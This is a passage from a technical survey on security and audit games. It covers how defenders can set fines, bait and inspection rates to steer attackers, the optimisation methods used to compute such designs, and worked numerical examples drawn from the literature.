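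However, the defender should make the fines equal only if her budget is large enough to deter the attacker completely. If it isn't, she should add the whole increase to the fine at target 1. With a total increase of 7, equal fines of 5.5 each don't deter the attacker, and she gets −0.93. Adding all 7 to the fine at target 1 gives her −0.17 instead. With a total increase of 7.3, equal fines deter him and give her zero, while adding it all to the fine at target 1 gives her −0.14.

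*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) reaches a related conclusion about the law, that the best sanctions for different acts are equal if the authorities can set enforcement separately for each act. The case for sanctions that rise with harm depends on a general level of enforcement that gives every act the same chance of capture. A patrol can give each target its own coverage, so it is closer to the case with equal sanctions, but the note derives the best policy for society, not for a defender with a limited design budget.

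Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, find the same sudden change from certain attack to none. In their model, the attacker can strike one facility at a cost or not attack, and the defender pays for protection. If the defender commits first, she either protects every facility worth attacking just enough to remove the attacker's gain, which prevents any attack, or leaves at least one below that level, which makes an attack certain. Protection above that level has no further benefit.

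Wu and Amin also show that a higher cost of attack never hurts the defender. That result doesn't hold in the two-target example once the fine at target 1 is large. There the defender gets 1/3 by luring the attacker and catching him two times out of three. If an attack cost him 0.2, she would have to guard target 2 more lightly so that he would still attack, and her payoff would fall to 0.17. In Wu and Amin's model, foiling an attack is no better for the defender than no attack, so she has no gain from luring the attacker that a higher cost could reduce.

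The modeller therefore needs to settle early whether the attacker can stay away. In *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2026) regard forced attack as a natural assumption in combat, where one side has already committed its forces. They regard it as a much stronger assumption in poaching or illegal fishing, where staying at home is easy and cheap. Much of the work on fines is motivated by poachers, and against them the defender should plan on a payoff of 1/3 rather than 2.

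### How far the example generalises

The weights c and 1 − c apply in any security game of this form because they come from the attacker's expected payoff. The ceiling of R/D on the attacked target's coverage also applies in any such game where the attacker can choose not to attack. Shi and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal design that makes the attacked target no less attractive and every other target no more attractive.

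Bait and a fine of the same size do not always have the same effect, even when the starting coverages match those in the example. Suppose the defender must protect a second copy of target 1 and has 1.625 guards, so that every target starts with the same coverage as before. Bait of 2 at target 2 now raises target 2's coverage to 0.471. A fine of 2 at one of the large targets raises it to only 0.425, and splitting the fine between them raises it to 0.429. Bait makes target 2 more attractive relative to both large targets at once, whereas the defender must divide the fine between them to make both less attractive. When there are many tempting targets and one that the defender is willing to see attacked, bait has an advantage, which she must weigh against the attackers it may bring in.

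Steering also assumes that the attacker can strike only once. If he could hit both targets in the example at the same time, he would, and no bait would draw him away from target 1. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) proves that when the attacker can hit several targets and the defender commits to a patrol, finding the best payoffs is weakly NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to work when the numbers can be very large. The same changes in payoffs can also have different effects if the defender can't commit to a patrol.

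Every design that draws the attack to target 2 also increases the defender's loss if the attacker chooses target 1 instead, because it moves coverage away from target 1. The attacker is still indifferent between the targets after the change, and the instability that Bulinski and colleagues describe remains. With the original payoffs, the defender loses 1.375 if he chooses target 1. This loss rises to 2.56 after the bait or the fine of 2, and to 6.33 at the ceiling of 2/3. She can still remedy the instability by moving a little coverage to target 1, but after a large change in payoffs she should be willing to give up more of her expected payoff for that margin than in the original game.

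## Computing the payoffs and the patrols together

When the payoffs are fixed, the defender finds her best patrol by solving one linear program for each target the attacker might strike. Shi and colleagues use the same method when she can also change the attacker's payoffs. For each of the n targets, they assume he strikes it and look for the best payoffs and coverages, then keep the best of the n results. But these n problems are no longer linear, and most of their paper deals with that difficulty.

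### The problem for one attacked target

Take a shared total budget B, and suppose the defender wants the attack to fall on target i. She makes that target more attractive to the attacker and the others less attractive, so from here on εⱼ and δⱼ stand for the sizes of the changes, without a sign. Her problem is to

maximise cᵢ,

subject to cᵢ(Pᵢᵃ + δᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ)(Rᵢᵃ + εᵢ) ≥ cⱼ(Pⱼᵃ − δⱼ) + (1 − cⱼ)(Rⱼᵃ − εⱼ) for every other target j,

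Σ (μⱼεⱼ + θⱼδⱼ) ≤ B and Σ cⱼ ≤ r,

where each coverage lies between 0 and 1, and rewards and penalties keep their signs. Maximising cᵢ is enough, because her payoff from an attack on target i rises with her coverage there. If the attacker can stay at home for a payoff of zero, the left-hand side of the first condition must also be at least zero.

That first condition, which makes the attacker prefer target i, causes all the trouble. Multiplied out, its left-hand side is

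Rᵢᵃ + εᵢ − cᵢ(Rᵢᵃ − Pᵢᵃ) − cᵢεᵢ + cᵢδᵢ.

If the payoffs are fixed, the last two terms are zero and the rest is linear in cᵢ. If the payoffs can change, those terms multiply one of the defender's decisions by another. This makes the problem non-convex, meaning that a plan halfway between two permitted plans might not be permitted.

The two-target example shows this even if the defender can change only the reward at target 1. If she leaves that reward unchanged, she can guard target 2 for 37.5% of the time and still have it attacked. If she cuts the reward by 4, she can guard target 2 for 50% of the time and still have it attacked. Halfway between these plans, she would cut the reward by 2 and guard target 2 for 43.75% of the time. But the attacker would then expect 1.5 from target 1 and 1.375 from target 2, so he would strike target 1.

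In a non-convex problem, a solver that improves a plan in small steps can stop at a plan that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Suppose, as in an earlier variant of the example, that target 1 has a copy and the defender has 1.625 guards. She has a budget of 4 and can cut only the rewards at these two large targets, at a cost of 1 per unit at the original and 1.2 at the copy. If she spends everything on the copy, she gets −0.75. Moving a little of the budget to the original makes her worse off, so the solver keeps everything on the copy, although moving the whole budget would give her −0.64. Each further unit cut from a reward saves more guard time than the last, so she does worse by dividing the budget than by concentrating it on one target.

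### What an optimal design looks like

Shi and colleagues narrow the search by proving that there is always an optimal design in which the defender spends nothing outside the attack set, on either guards or payoff changes. If cutting a target's reward has pushed it out of the set, she can undo part of the cut until the attacker finds that target, unguarded, exactly as attractive as the one he strikes. In this design she raises payoffs only at the attacked target and lowers them only at other targets, so the problem above can fix the direction of every change in advance.

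The theorem also limits how she combines changes to the reward and penalty at a single target. Coverage determines which change has the larger effect, so she makes whichever gives more for its cost and turns to the other only when the first reaches its limit. At the attacked target, she can raise the reward without limit but can lower the penalty only to zero, so if she changes both, she has removed the penalty completely. At any other target, she can raise the penalty without limit but can lower the reward only to zero, so if she changes both, the reward there is zero.

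For example, suppose the defender has a budget of 6 and can spend it only at target 2. Spending it all on bait gives her a coverage of 0.545 there and a payoff of −0.27. The attacker is then more likely to be caught than to escape, so she would do better to reduce the penalty first. If she spends 2 to remove the whole penalty and the other 4 on bait, her coverage rises to 0.556 and her payoff to −0.22.

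By the theorem, at least one optimal design has this form, but others may not. In the example with a budget of 4, every permitted mixture was equally good. The defender still has to solve the hard part, which is deciding how much of the budget to use at each target.

### Working in round amounts

To get an answer with a known margin of error, Shi and colleagues let payoffs change only in steps of a fixed size ρ₀. This is often realistic, for example when a ranger sets fines in round amounts. Fixed steps also let them turn each subproblem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can find the exact optimum of such programs, though sometimes slowly.

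The conversion starts by writing each new payoff in binary. With steps of 1, a reward of 6 is 4 + 2, or 110 in binary, and the program chooses the digits. The product of the reward and the coverage then splits into products of the coverage and a single digit:

6c = 4 × (1 × c) + 2 × (1 × c) + 1 × (0 × c).

Since a digit y is either 0 or 1, its product with c is either 0 or c. The program gives the product a variable of its own, α, and imposes

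0 ≤ α ≤ y and c − (1 − y) ≤ α ≤ c.

The first pair of inequalities makes α zero if y is 0, and the second pair makes α equal to c if y is 1. These constraints are all linear, so no product of two decisions remains. Penalties work in the same way.

This program finds the best design on the grid of steps, but the true optimum may lie between grid points. To bound the loss, take the true optimum and round every change down to the grid. The plan stays within the budget. Rounding lowers the attacker's expected payoff at target i by at most ρ₀ and raises it at any other target by at most ρ₀, so he may now prefer another target by up to 2ρ₀. The defender can win him back by guarding target i a little less. Each unit of coverage she removes there raises his expected payoff by his new reward minus his new penalty, which is at least Rᵢᵃ, so removing 2ρ₀/Rᵢᵃ is always enough. Her loss is therefore at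 most

max over i of 2ρ₀(Rᵢᵈ − Pᵢᵈ)/Rᵢᵃ.

(The preprint states this theorem with the defender's reward in the denominator, but the proof and the published version by Shi and colleagues use the attacker's reward.) The argument also works only if the original payoffs are multiples of the step, because otherwise the program cannot leave a payoff unchanged.

In the two-target example, the bound is 3ρ₀, so the defender would need a step ρ₀ of 1/300 to guarantee a result within 0.01 of the optimum. That takes about a dozen binary digits for each payoff. Halving the step adds only one digit to each payoff, so greater precision requires few extra variables, but each extra digit can double the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. The bound can also be much larger than the actual loss. With a step of 1 and a budget of 2, the bound is 3, but the actual loss is zero because the best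 design uses whole units.

Blocki and colleagues discretise punishments in audit games in a similar way. But their algorithms, including those for one common fine, change only penalties, and Shi and colleagues found that the central technique does not work when rewards can also change.

### Discarding targets early

With n targets, the defender has n of these programs to solve. Branch and bound lets her skip a program if even an optimistic bound on its result is worse than a result she already has.

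For the result in hand, Shi and colleagues try two simple designs for each target. One spends the whole budget on bait there. The other removes as much of the penalty there as the budget allows and spends anything left on bait. Each design fixes the payoffs, so a quick algorithm finds the coverage. They use a version of ORIGAMI that finds the size of the attack set by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, which brings the running time down from order n² to order n log n. (Clanin and Bhattacharya credit a method of the same speed to Lerma and colleagues in 2011.)

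The generous estimate assumes the defender can spend her full budget separately on the reward and on the penalty at every target, always in the direction that favours an attack on target i. No design that stays within the budget can give her more than this estimate. In the two-target example with a budget of 0.5, bait at target 2 gives her −1.03. The generous estimate for an attack on target 1 is −1.75, so she can discard target 1 without solving its program. With a budget of 2, the estimate for target 1 rises to 0.5, above the −0.78 she gets from bait at target 2, so she has to solve the program, which gives her only −1.43.

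The published pseudocode uses a less generous estimate. It gives each of the other targets the budget only once, cutting the reward first, and gives the attacked target either bait or a softer penalty, whichever helps the defender less. In the example with a budget of 2, the estimate for target 1 is −1, which is low enough to discard the target, correctly in this case. But the estimate is not a true upper bound. If target 2 carried no penalty and the defender had 1.5 guards and a budget of 1, the pseudocode would put the highest possible coverage of target 2 at 0.821, although a fine of 1 at target 1 achieves 0.833. A program that follows the pseudocode could therefore discard the target with the best design, and the error bound would no longer apply.

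For the targets that survive, the result in hand still helps. To beat it, target i needs at least a certain coverage, and adding that as a constraint shortens the search. (The pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

### When the budget is small

The problem is much simpler if all changes cost the same per unit and the budget is no larger than the smallest reward or penalty in the game. Shi and colleagues prove that in this case an optimal design exists that changes the payoffs of only the attacked target and at most one other target.

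The proof compares how much a unit of budget can shift the attacker's expected payoff at different targets. At the attacked target, either the chance of capture or the chance of escape is at least one half, so a unit spent on the penalty or the reward, whichever is more likely to apply, shifts the expected payoff by at least half a unit. At any other target, a unit shifts it by at most one. Suppose the defender has made two other targets less attractive. She can partly undo both changes, so that each target becomes more attractive by the same small amount, and then make the attacked target more attractive by that amount too. This frees at least as much budget as it uses. She can repeat it until at most one other target remains changed. The limit on the budget ensures that the penalty at the attacked target is large enough for these changes.

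The defender can then try every pair of targets and, for each pair, every split of the budget in steps of size η. Each trial fixes the payoffs, so it needs only one run of the fast ORIGAMI. The error is again at most 2η(Rᵢᵈ − Pᵢᵈ)/Rᵢᵃ at the worst target. For any fixed η, the running time is polynomial in the number of targets, but it still grows quickly. With 250 targets and 100 steps, the defender would solve about 25 million games. Shi and colleagues report no experiments with this method.

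The condition is also strict, because the smallest reward or penalty across all targets limits the budget. In the two-target example, a budget of 2 just qualifies. If a caught attacker lost nothing at even one target, the limit would be zero.

### Ranges and core zones

If each payoff has its own permitted range, the defender can set it without drawing on a shared budget. For each target i, she sets the attacker's reward and penalty at i as high as their ranges allow and all other rewards and penalties as low as possible. This fixes the payoffs and leaves an ordinary security game. Solving all n games takes O(n² log n) time and gives an exact answer.

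The defender still has to check every target, because the ranges can change which one she wants attacked. In the two-target example, suppose each payoff can move by up to 2. If she designs for an attack on target 2, she can guard it 62.5% of the time and gets 0.125. If she designs for an attack on target 1, she can guard it 87.5% of the time and gets 0.5, so she prefers an attack on target 1. With a shared budget of 2, she strongly preferred an attack on target 2. Her preference changes because the ranges let her make all four payoff changes at once, and an attack on target 1 is no longer bad for her when that target is well guarded.

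This game is also the generous estimate from the branch-and-bound method, with a range of width B around every payoff. A defender with a shared budget can therefore quickly find an upper limit on her gain before deciding whether the full computation is worth the effort.

The L0 budget, which limits the number of penalties the defender may change, needs a different method. An unlimited penalty effectively removes a target from the game. The defender either removes as many targets as her budget allows or removes one fewer and cancels the penalty at the target she wants attacked. She must still choose which targets to remove, and with 100 targets and 50 removals there are about 10²⁹ choices.

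The formula for coverage makes the choice manageable. Let Eₖ again be 1/(Rₖᵃ − Pₖᵃ), and let the sums run over the other targets in the attack set. The coverage of target i is then

cᵢ = Eᵢ × [r + Σ (Rᵢᵃ − Rₖᵃ)Eₖ] / [Eᵢ + Σ Eₖ].

Removing target k sets Eₖ to zero, which deletes one term from the top of the fraction and one from the bottom. The defender wants the deletions that leave the largest ratio, which is the same as choosing a subset with the highest weighted average. In 1997, David Eppstein and Daniel Hirschberg published a method that solves that problem in time proportional to the number of items. Shi and colleagues run it for every combination of an attacked target and a candidate attack set, about n² in all, so the total time is of order n³. They then check that the resulting coverages are possible, and separately handle the case in which the defender guards some target all the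 time.

Repeatedly making the single most useful change can fail badly. Shi and colleagues show this in a game with one guard and three targets, where the attacker's penalty is −10 at every target.

| | Attacker's reward | Defender, no guard | Defender, attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Target 3 | 1 | −10 | 10 |

The defender can change two penalties. Her best plan is to remove targets 1 and 2 and guard target 3 all the time, for a payoff of 10. The step-by-step rule misses this plan because it picks one change at a time, and the usefulness of each removal depends on the others. Removing target 2 alone gives her 0, while cancelling the penalty there gives her 0.29, so the rule cancels the penalty and can then reach only 0.476.

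The payoff of 10 depends on the assumption that the attacker must strike somewhere, because in the best plan he attacks a target where a guard is certain to catch him.

### The simulations

Shi and colleagues tested the shared-budget methods on random games, with 60 games for each size. Small games had 5 to 25 targets and large ones had 50 to 250. They drew the payoffs as whole numbers between 1 and 2n, with a minus sign for penalties, and drew the budget and unit costs between 1 and 4n. They set the step ρ₀ so that the error bound was one half. They solved the mixed-integer programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver, under a 15-minute time limit.

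They compared their branch-and-bound method with solving the n mixed-integer programs without pruning, with solving a single large program that combines all n, and with applying IPOPT, a standard local solver, directly to the non-convex problems. On small games, branch and bound found better solutions than IPOPT in about the same time and was faster than the two mixed-integer baselines. Those two baselines ran out of time on large games, which is unsurprising given the size of the programs. With 250 targets, the required step is typically around a thousandth, so each payoff needs about 19 binary digits and each of the 250 programs has roughly 9,500 yes-or-no variables.

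IPOPT, which offers no guarantee at all, did nearly as well as branch and bound on the large games. Branch and bound was faster on average and found better solutions at three of the five sizes, while the two were nearly equal at the other two. In the charts of an earlier workshop version by Shi and colleagues, IPOPT's average shortfall on large games stays within 8%. Traps like the one with the two large targets exist, then, but they seem to do little harm in games of this kind. (The comparison is rough, because it divides the difference between two payoffs by one of them, and that ratio means little when the payoff is close to zero.)

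The simple designs that branch and bound starts from did better still. Spending the whole budget at the attacked target came within 0.39% of the optimum on average. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues drew the budget and the unit costs from the same range. At a typical target, the whole budget therefore buys a change of about one unit, while the payoffs average about n, so dividing the budget cleverly gains little. The shortcut may not work as well for a defender with more to spend.

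The results for the L0 budget are averages over 22 random games in which the defender could change half of the penalties. The n³ method stayed fast up to 250 targets. A mixed-integer program for the same problem slowed sharply above 100 targets and, with one guard for every ten targets, mostly reached its five-minute limit. Two step-by-step rules were quick but produced payoffs significantly below the achievable level. The better one is the rule that fails in the three-target game. The other starts with the target where an uncaught attack hurts the defender most, and can remove the one target she should have kept.

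None of these experiments includes the defender's payoff in the original game, before any change to the attacker's payoffs. They measure how quickly and accurately each method solves the design problem, but not how much the design improves the defender's payoff. Shi and colleagues write in their introduction that a well-chosen payoff structure may give the defender much better results with the same or fewer guards. The simulations don't test that claim, although a single run of ORIGAMI on each original game would have been enough. The missing baseline also makes the 0.39% shortfall hard to judge, because it would be a large part of the gain if the best design improved on the original game by only 1%.

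### Global solvers since 2018

Shi and colleagues worked in steps because, they wrote in 2018, no existing solver could guarantee a global optimum for the non-convex subproblems. That is no longer true. According to a reply to Liu on Gurobi's support forum, in *Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP (bilinear terms + binaries)*, the solver has handled products of variables globally since version 9.0. It searches the whole space of solutions and reports a valid bound on how good any of them could be.

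*Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers* (2026) outlines the method. Gurobi gives each product a variable of its own and confines it between linear bounds, known as a McCormick envelope. If c lies between 0 and 1 and ε between 0 and 2, the envelope for their product w is

w ≥ 0, w ≥ 2c + ε − 2, w ≤ 2c and w ≤ ε.

At c = 0.5 and ε = 1, the true product is 0.5, but the envelope allows anything from 0 to 1. The solver therefore splits the range of ε, say at 1, and builds a tighter envelope for each half. Both new envelopes allow only 0.5 at c = 0.5 and ε = 1. The solver keeps splitting and discards any piece whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. The inequalities for α in the discretised program also form a McCormick envelope, which is exact without any splitting because one factor can only be 0 or 1.

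A defender can now give the original subproblems to such a solver and receive a certified answer without choosing a step, but the solver may be slow. Each subproblem contains two products for every target, so a game with 250 targets has 500 per subproblem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2024) found that Gurobi's general method converges slowly when a problem contains many products. Newer versions are faster, and Gurobi reports that version 13 solves hard non-convex problems of this class 2.68 times as fast as version 12. That figure comes from the company's own benchmark, whose instances are not security games.

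### General bilevel software

A modeller can also leave the attacker's choice inside the problem and use general-purpose bilevel software. Most such tools replace the inner optimisation with conditions that hold exactly when its solution is optimal. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that, for this to be valid, the inner problem must be convex and satisfy strong duality, which means that its best value equals that of a companion problem, its dual.

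The attacker's problem meets both requirements. Let qⱼ be the probability that he strikes target j, and let v be his best available payoff. His choice is optimal exactly when

v ≥ Uⱼᵃ and qⱼ(v − Uⱼᵃ) = 0 for every target j,

where the probabilities are at least zero and add up to 1. In words, he never strikes a target that is worth less to him than v. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of his problem. A modeller can replace the second set of conditions with the single equation v = Σ qⱼUⱼᵃ, which comes from strong duality. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) sets out both versions for another class of problems and notes that they are equivalent. Either way, the result is an ordinary problem with one level, but it still contains products of variables, so it is still non-convex.

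Software can do this rewriting automatically. *BilevelJuMP.jl* (2022) describes a package for the Julia programming language that does so and passes the result to standard solvers. BLVPY, a newer Python package by Zhu and Boedecker, accepts a wider range of formulas for the inner problem. Conditions that force a product to be exactly zero cause trouble for many solvers, so BLVPY first allows the sum of these products to be as large as 0.1. By default, it then divides this limit by ten each round until the limit reaches one millionth, starting each round from the previous solution.

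Zhu and Boedecker prove that if the final solution meets its constraints with a limit of ε, the attacker's reply is at most ε worse for him than his best one. In the two-target example, that slack would let the defender overstate her payoff by about 0.3ε, which is negligible. But the guarantee covers only the attacker's reply, and the defender's plan may be far from her best because the underlying solver is local (IPOPT by default). BLVPY can start from several random points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the plan is close to her best.

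In their security example, the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender chooses only the coverage, so the example doesn't test payoff design. They compare the resulting loss only with the losses under evenly spread guards and no guards, which doesn't show how close that coverage is to the optimum.

Adding payoff design to their model would also take some care. BLVPY requires the inner problem's data to be linear in the outer decisions (apart from constants), but the attacker's expected payoff multiplies a coverage by a reward or penalty, and the defender would now choose both. A modeller could probably get around this by making the expected payoff at each target a separate outer decision and moving the product into an outer constraint, where the software allows it.

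For the games in this section, solving a separate subproblem for each target is still better than using general bilevel software. Once the modeller fixes the attacked target, the attacker's problem reduces to n − 1 inequalities, and a global solver can certify the answer. General bilevel software is more useful when the attacker has too many possible replies to try one by one, for example when he moves through a network in several steps.

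## Setting fines together with inspections

A defender with a design budget may make a different change at every target, but many inspectors choose only how often to inspect and how large to make a single fine. Economists studied this choice long before anyone formalized security games, and they first concluded that the fine should be as large as possible.

### The case for the largest fine

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits like anyone else. Suppose he faces a probability p of conviction followed by a fine f, and cares only about his average loss, pf. A higher fine can then substitute for more detection at lower cost. A 1% chance of paying $10,000 deters him exactly as much as a 10% chance of paying $1,000, but it takes far fewer police and courts.

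Becker writes society's loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where O is the number of offences, D is their net harm, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. For fines, b is about zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison it is above 1. If O depends only on pf, the authority can cut p and raise f in proportion. The harm and the cost of punishment stay the same and C falls, so the authority should keep going until p is close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, state this as a rule. Whenever the fine is below the maximum possible fine F, the authority should raise it to F and lower the probability of detection from p to pf/F.

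In Becker's model, a more harmful offence usually calls for both more detection and more punishment, even though the two are substitutes. He points out that in the United States in 1960, the more serious felonies had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

### One fine for every record

Blocki and colleagues started from Becker in their work on audit games, but their model includes a cost that can limit the fine. In the model, a hospital employee looks at a patient's record without a good reason, and the hospital has time to audit one of n records. If it audits the wrong one, an outsider such as a journalist or a regulator exposes the violation, which hurts the hospital more than finding it itself would have. If it audits the right one, the employee pays a fine x, which is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every record. Either way, the hospital bears a cost ax for having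 the fine. The hospital commits to its audit plan in advance, as the defender does in a security game, and fines would work differently without this commitment.

For each record i that the employee might choose, the hospital solves this problem:

choose the coverages c and the fine x to maximise cᵢRᵢᵈ + (1 − cᵢ)Pᵢᵈ − ax,

subject to cⱼ(Pⱼᵃ − x) + (1 − cⱼ)Rⱼᵃ ≤ cᵢ(Pᵢᵃ − x) + (1 − cᵢ)Rᵢᵃ for every other record j,

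0 ≤ cⱼ ≤ 1 for every record j, c₁ + … + cₙ = 1, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

It then keeps the best of the n results. Pᵃ is the employee's payoff from an audited violation before the fine, and it need not be negative here. This problem is non-convex, like the one with a shared budget, although the fine adds only one variable.

Take a hospital with two records. Apart from any fine, an audit costs the employee 1 at either record. Record 1 is worth 0.5 more to him than record 2. Catching him at record 2 instead of missing him there is worth 4 to the hospital, and a is 0.5. Suppose the hospital wants him to choose record 2. It audits that record as much as it can without sending him to record 1, which requires (1 + x)(c₁ − c₂) to be at least 0.5. The highest possible coverage of record 2 is therefore

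c₂ = 1/2 − 1/(4(1 + x)).

Leaving out a constant, the hospital's payoff is 4c₂ − 0.5x, or

2 − 1/(1 + x) − x/2.

This is highest where (1 + x)² = 2, so the best fine is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Fine | Coverage of record 2 | Hospital's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.323 | 1.086 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.000 |

The maximum fine is no better than no fine at all. Becker's argument fails here because setting the fine causes the hospital a loss of ax even when nobody is fined. This loss is therefore a reason to set a lower fine. By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell show that if collecting a fine costs the state k, the state should add k to the fine, because the offender causes that expense.

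Another limitation of the single fine is that it pushes the employee away from the records that the hospital audits most, because he is most likely to pay it there. In the example, the hospital audits record 1 more often, so the fine pushes him towards record 2, as the hospital wants. If the hospital wanted him to choose record 1 instead, the fine would make this harder. The coverage of record 1 could then be at most 1/2 + 1/(4(1 + x)), which falls as x rises, so the best fine would be zero even if fines cost nothing.

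The same limitation applies in the two-target example. If the attacker must attack, a common fine cannot raise the coverage of target 2 above one half, but a fine at target 1 alone can.

### Why the hospital cannot simply search for the best fine

Once the hospital fixes x, the rest of its problem is a linear program. The hospital can find the best x by binary search only if the payoff has a single peak. It would try the fine in the middle of the range, check whether a slightly larger one is better, discard the half on the wrong side, and repeat.

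Blocki and colleagues warn that it may have several, and their sequel gives an example with seven records. (The utilities in its table must be wrong, because they make the payoff fall steadily as the fine rises.) Three records are enough to show the problem. Suppose the hospital wants the employee to attack record C, where catching the employee is again worth 4, and let a be 0.01.

| Record | Value to the employee, compared with C | Cost to him of an audit, before the fine |
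|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 less | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 more | 1 |
| C | the same | 1 |

With no fine, the hospital gets 1.20 by auditing B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, which makes all three records equally attractive to the employee. A small fine makes B and C less attractive to him but not A, which the hospital was not auditing. The hospital now has to audit A as well, and it has to do so often because an audit there barely hurts him apart from the fine. At a fine of 0.5, its payoff falls to 1.08. With larger fines, each audit of A deters him more, and the payoff recovers to 1.10 at the maximum fine. A binary search would start at 0.5, find that a slightly larger fine helps, and discard the lower half of the range, which contains the best fine.

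Deterrence can also create a second peak in the defender's payoff. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example can stay away, and the defender pays 0.2 for each unit of a common fine. Her payoff is −1.125 with no fine and −0.73 with a fine of 3.66, which is just enough to stop the attack altogether. With a fine of 2 her payoff is −1.4, so if she compared only that fine with no fine, she might wrongly conclude that fines are not worth their cost.

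### How the approximation scheme works

The hospital could instead try many evenly spaced fines and keep the best. Blocki and colleagues object that the error is at least a times the spacing. If the inputs have K binary digits, a can be as large as 2ᴷ, so the number of fines to try could double with every extra digit.

Like ORIGAMI, their own method relies on a fact about the best plan. Except in some special cases, which the method checks separately, the hospital audits only records that are as attractive to the employee as the one he chooses, and it doesn't audit the ones worth least to him.

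The method therefore sorts the records by their value when unaudited and tries each of the at most n possible cut-offs. For each cut-off, the inequalities above it become equations, and solving them gives the coverage of the chosen record as a ratio of two polynomials in the fine. The best fine is then either at the end of a permitted range or at a point where the derivative of the payoff is zero. Such points are roots of a polynomial, which standard algorithms can compute to any number of digits.

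In the two-record example, the polynomial equation is (1 + x)² = 2. Its root is irrational, so a program can't write out the best fine exactly and can only approximate it. The running time for each chosen record is of order n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The running time therefore grows slowly with added precision but quickly with the number of records, n, since n⁵ is already ten billion for 100 records.

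The grid is often good enough in practice. For the experiments in their follow-up paper, Blocki and colleagues use a spacing of 0.005 and argue that nobody knows the inputs precisely enough to need a finer grid. In the two-record example, that spacing would give a fine of 0.415 and lose less than a millionth.

### Several inspectors and separate fines

The sequel gives the hospital several inspectors, each of whom can audit only certain records. For example, a manager may be responsible only for her own staff, and a privacy specialist may not be able to judge a financial violation. One could model this directly by choosing a probability for every pair of inspector and record, but Blocki and colleagues found a way to keep only one coverage per record. If only two inspectors can audit a group of five records, the coverages of those five can add up to at most 2. They prove that if the coverages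 meet this kind of limit for every such group, some lottery over assignments that the inspectors can carry out produces them.

The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of inspectors. It stays manageable if the records fall into a few types, or if most managers audit only their direct subordinates. In those cases the approximation scheme still applies. The table gives average running times over five random games, with and without the shortcut.

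| Game | Targets | Inspectors | With shortcut | Without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 100 | 10 | 12 min | 15 min |
| Audit | 200 | 100 | 81 min | 234 min |
| Security, no fine | 3,000 | 500 | 28 min | 8,500 min (estimate) |
| Security, no fine | 5,000 | 1,000 | 119 min | 110,000 min (estimate) |

Blocki and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to three times for audit games. They also report speed-ups of over a hundred times for security games, but that figure depends on estimates, because they stopped the slow method after 12 hours and extrapolated its total running time from the share of the work it had finished. The last of these estimates is about 76 days.

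The hospital may also be able to set a different fine for each record, each at its own price. It should then set no fine for the record it wants the employee to choose, since a fine there would cost money and discourage him from choosing it. For every other record, the coverage multiplied by the total cost of an audit to him, including the fine, must be at least a certain amount, which is constant once the hospital fixes the coverage of the chosen record. The pairs of coverage and fine that satisfy this condition then form a convex region, so a standard solver can find the best ones. The hospital repeats this for a grid of coverages of the chosen record and keeps the best result.

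Separate fines can work much better than a common one. In the two-record example, suppose a fine at record 1 alone also costs 0.5 per unit. The hospital would then set that fine at the maximum of 1, audit both records equally often and get 1.5, compared with 1.086 from the best common fine. The largest fine is best here because it applies only to the record the hospital wants the employee to avoid.

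### Many people who may lie

An audit game has one violator, whereas *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* deals with a large population of claimants. Its main example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with countable assets below $2,000. The agency cannot check every claim.

Each person has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. A report of type k earns a payment pay(k). The agency audits a share pₖ of these reports at a fixed cost each, and anyone it catches lying pays a penalty pen(k), which is at least as large as the payment. A false report of type k is therefore worth

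pay(k) − pₖ pen(k)

to whoever makes it, whatever his true type. This produces a threshold. Let u be the value of the most profitable lie. People whose honest payment is above u tell the truth, people whose honest payment is below u lie, and all the liars choose reports worth u.

When people are indifferent between reports, the model assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. As with the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, this can leave the agency without a best policy. In one example, half the people are of a low type with an honest payment of 1, and half are of a high type with a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the high type is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the agency audits a share p of the high reports, a low type who lies expects 2 − 4p, so he lies when p is below 1/4 and tells the truth when it is above. The agency's payoff is p if all the low types lie and 2 − p/2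 if they all tell the truth. Its payoff approaches 1.875 as p falls towards 1/4, but at exactly 1/4 the low types are indifferent, so the model assumes they lie and the agency gets 0.25. No audit rate is therefore optimal. An algorithm can still find a policy within any chosen margin of the upper limit, in time proportional to the square of the number of types.

The agency does not always gain by enforcing honesty. In a simulation with three types, when most people were of the highest type, the best policy let everyone claim to be of that type.

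The paper proves that a higher penalty never hurts the agency or reduces total welfare. If the penalty for a false report doubles, the agency can audit that report half as often. Every lie is then worth the same as before, and the agency collects the same penalties on average while paying for half as many audits. In the example, raising the penalty from 4 to 8 lowers the critical audit rate to 1/8 and raises the upper limit on the agency's payoff from 1.875 to 1.9375.

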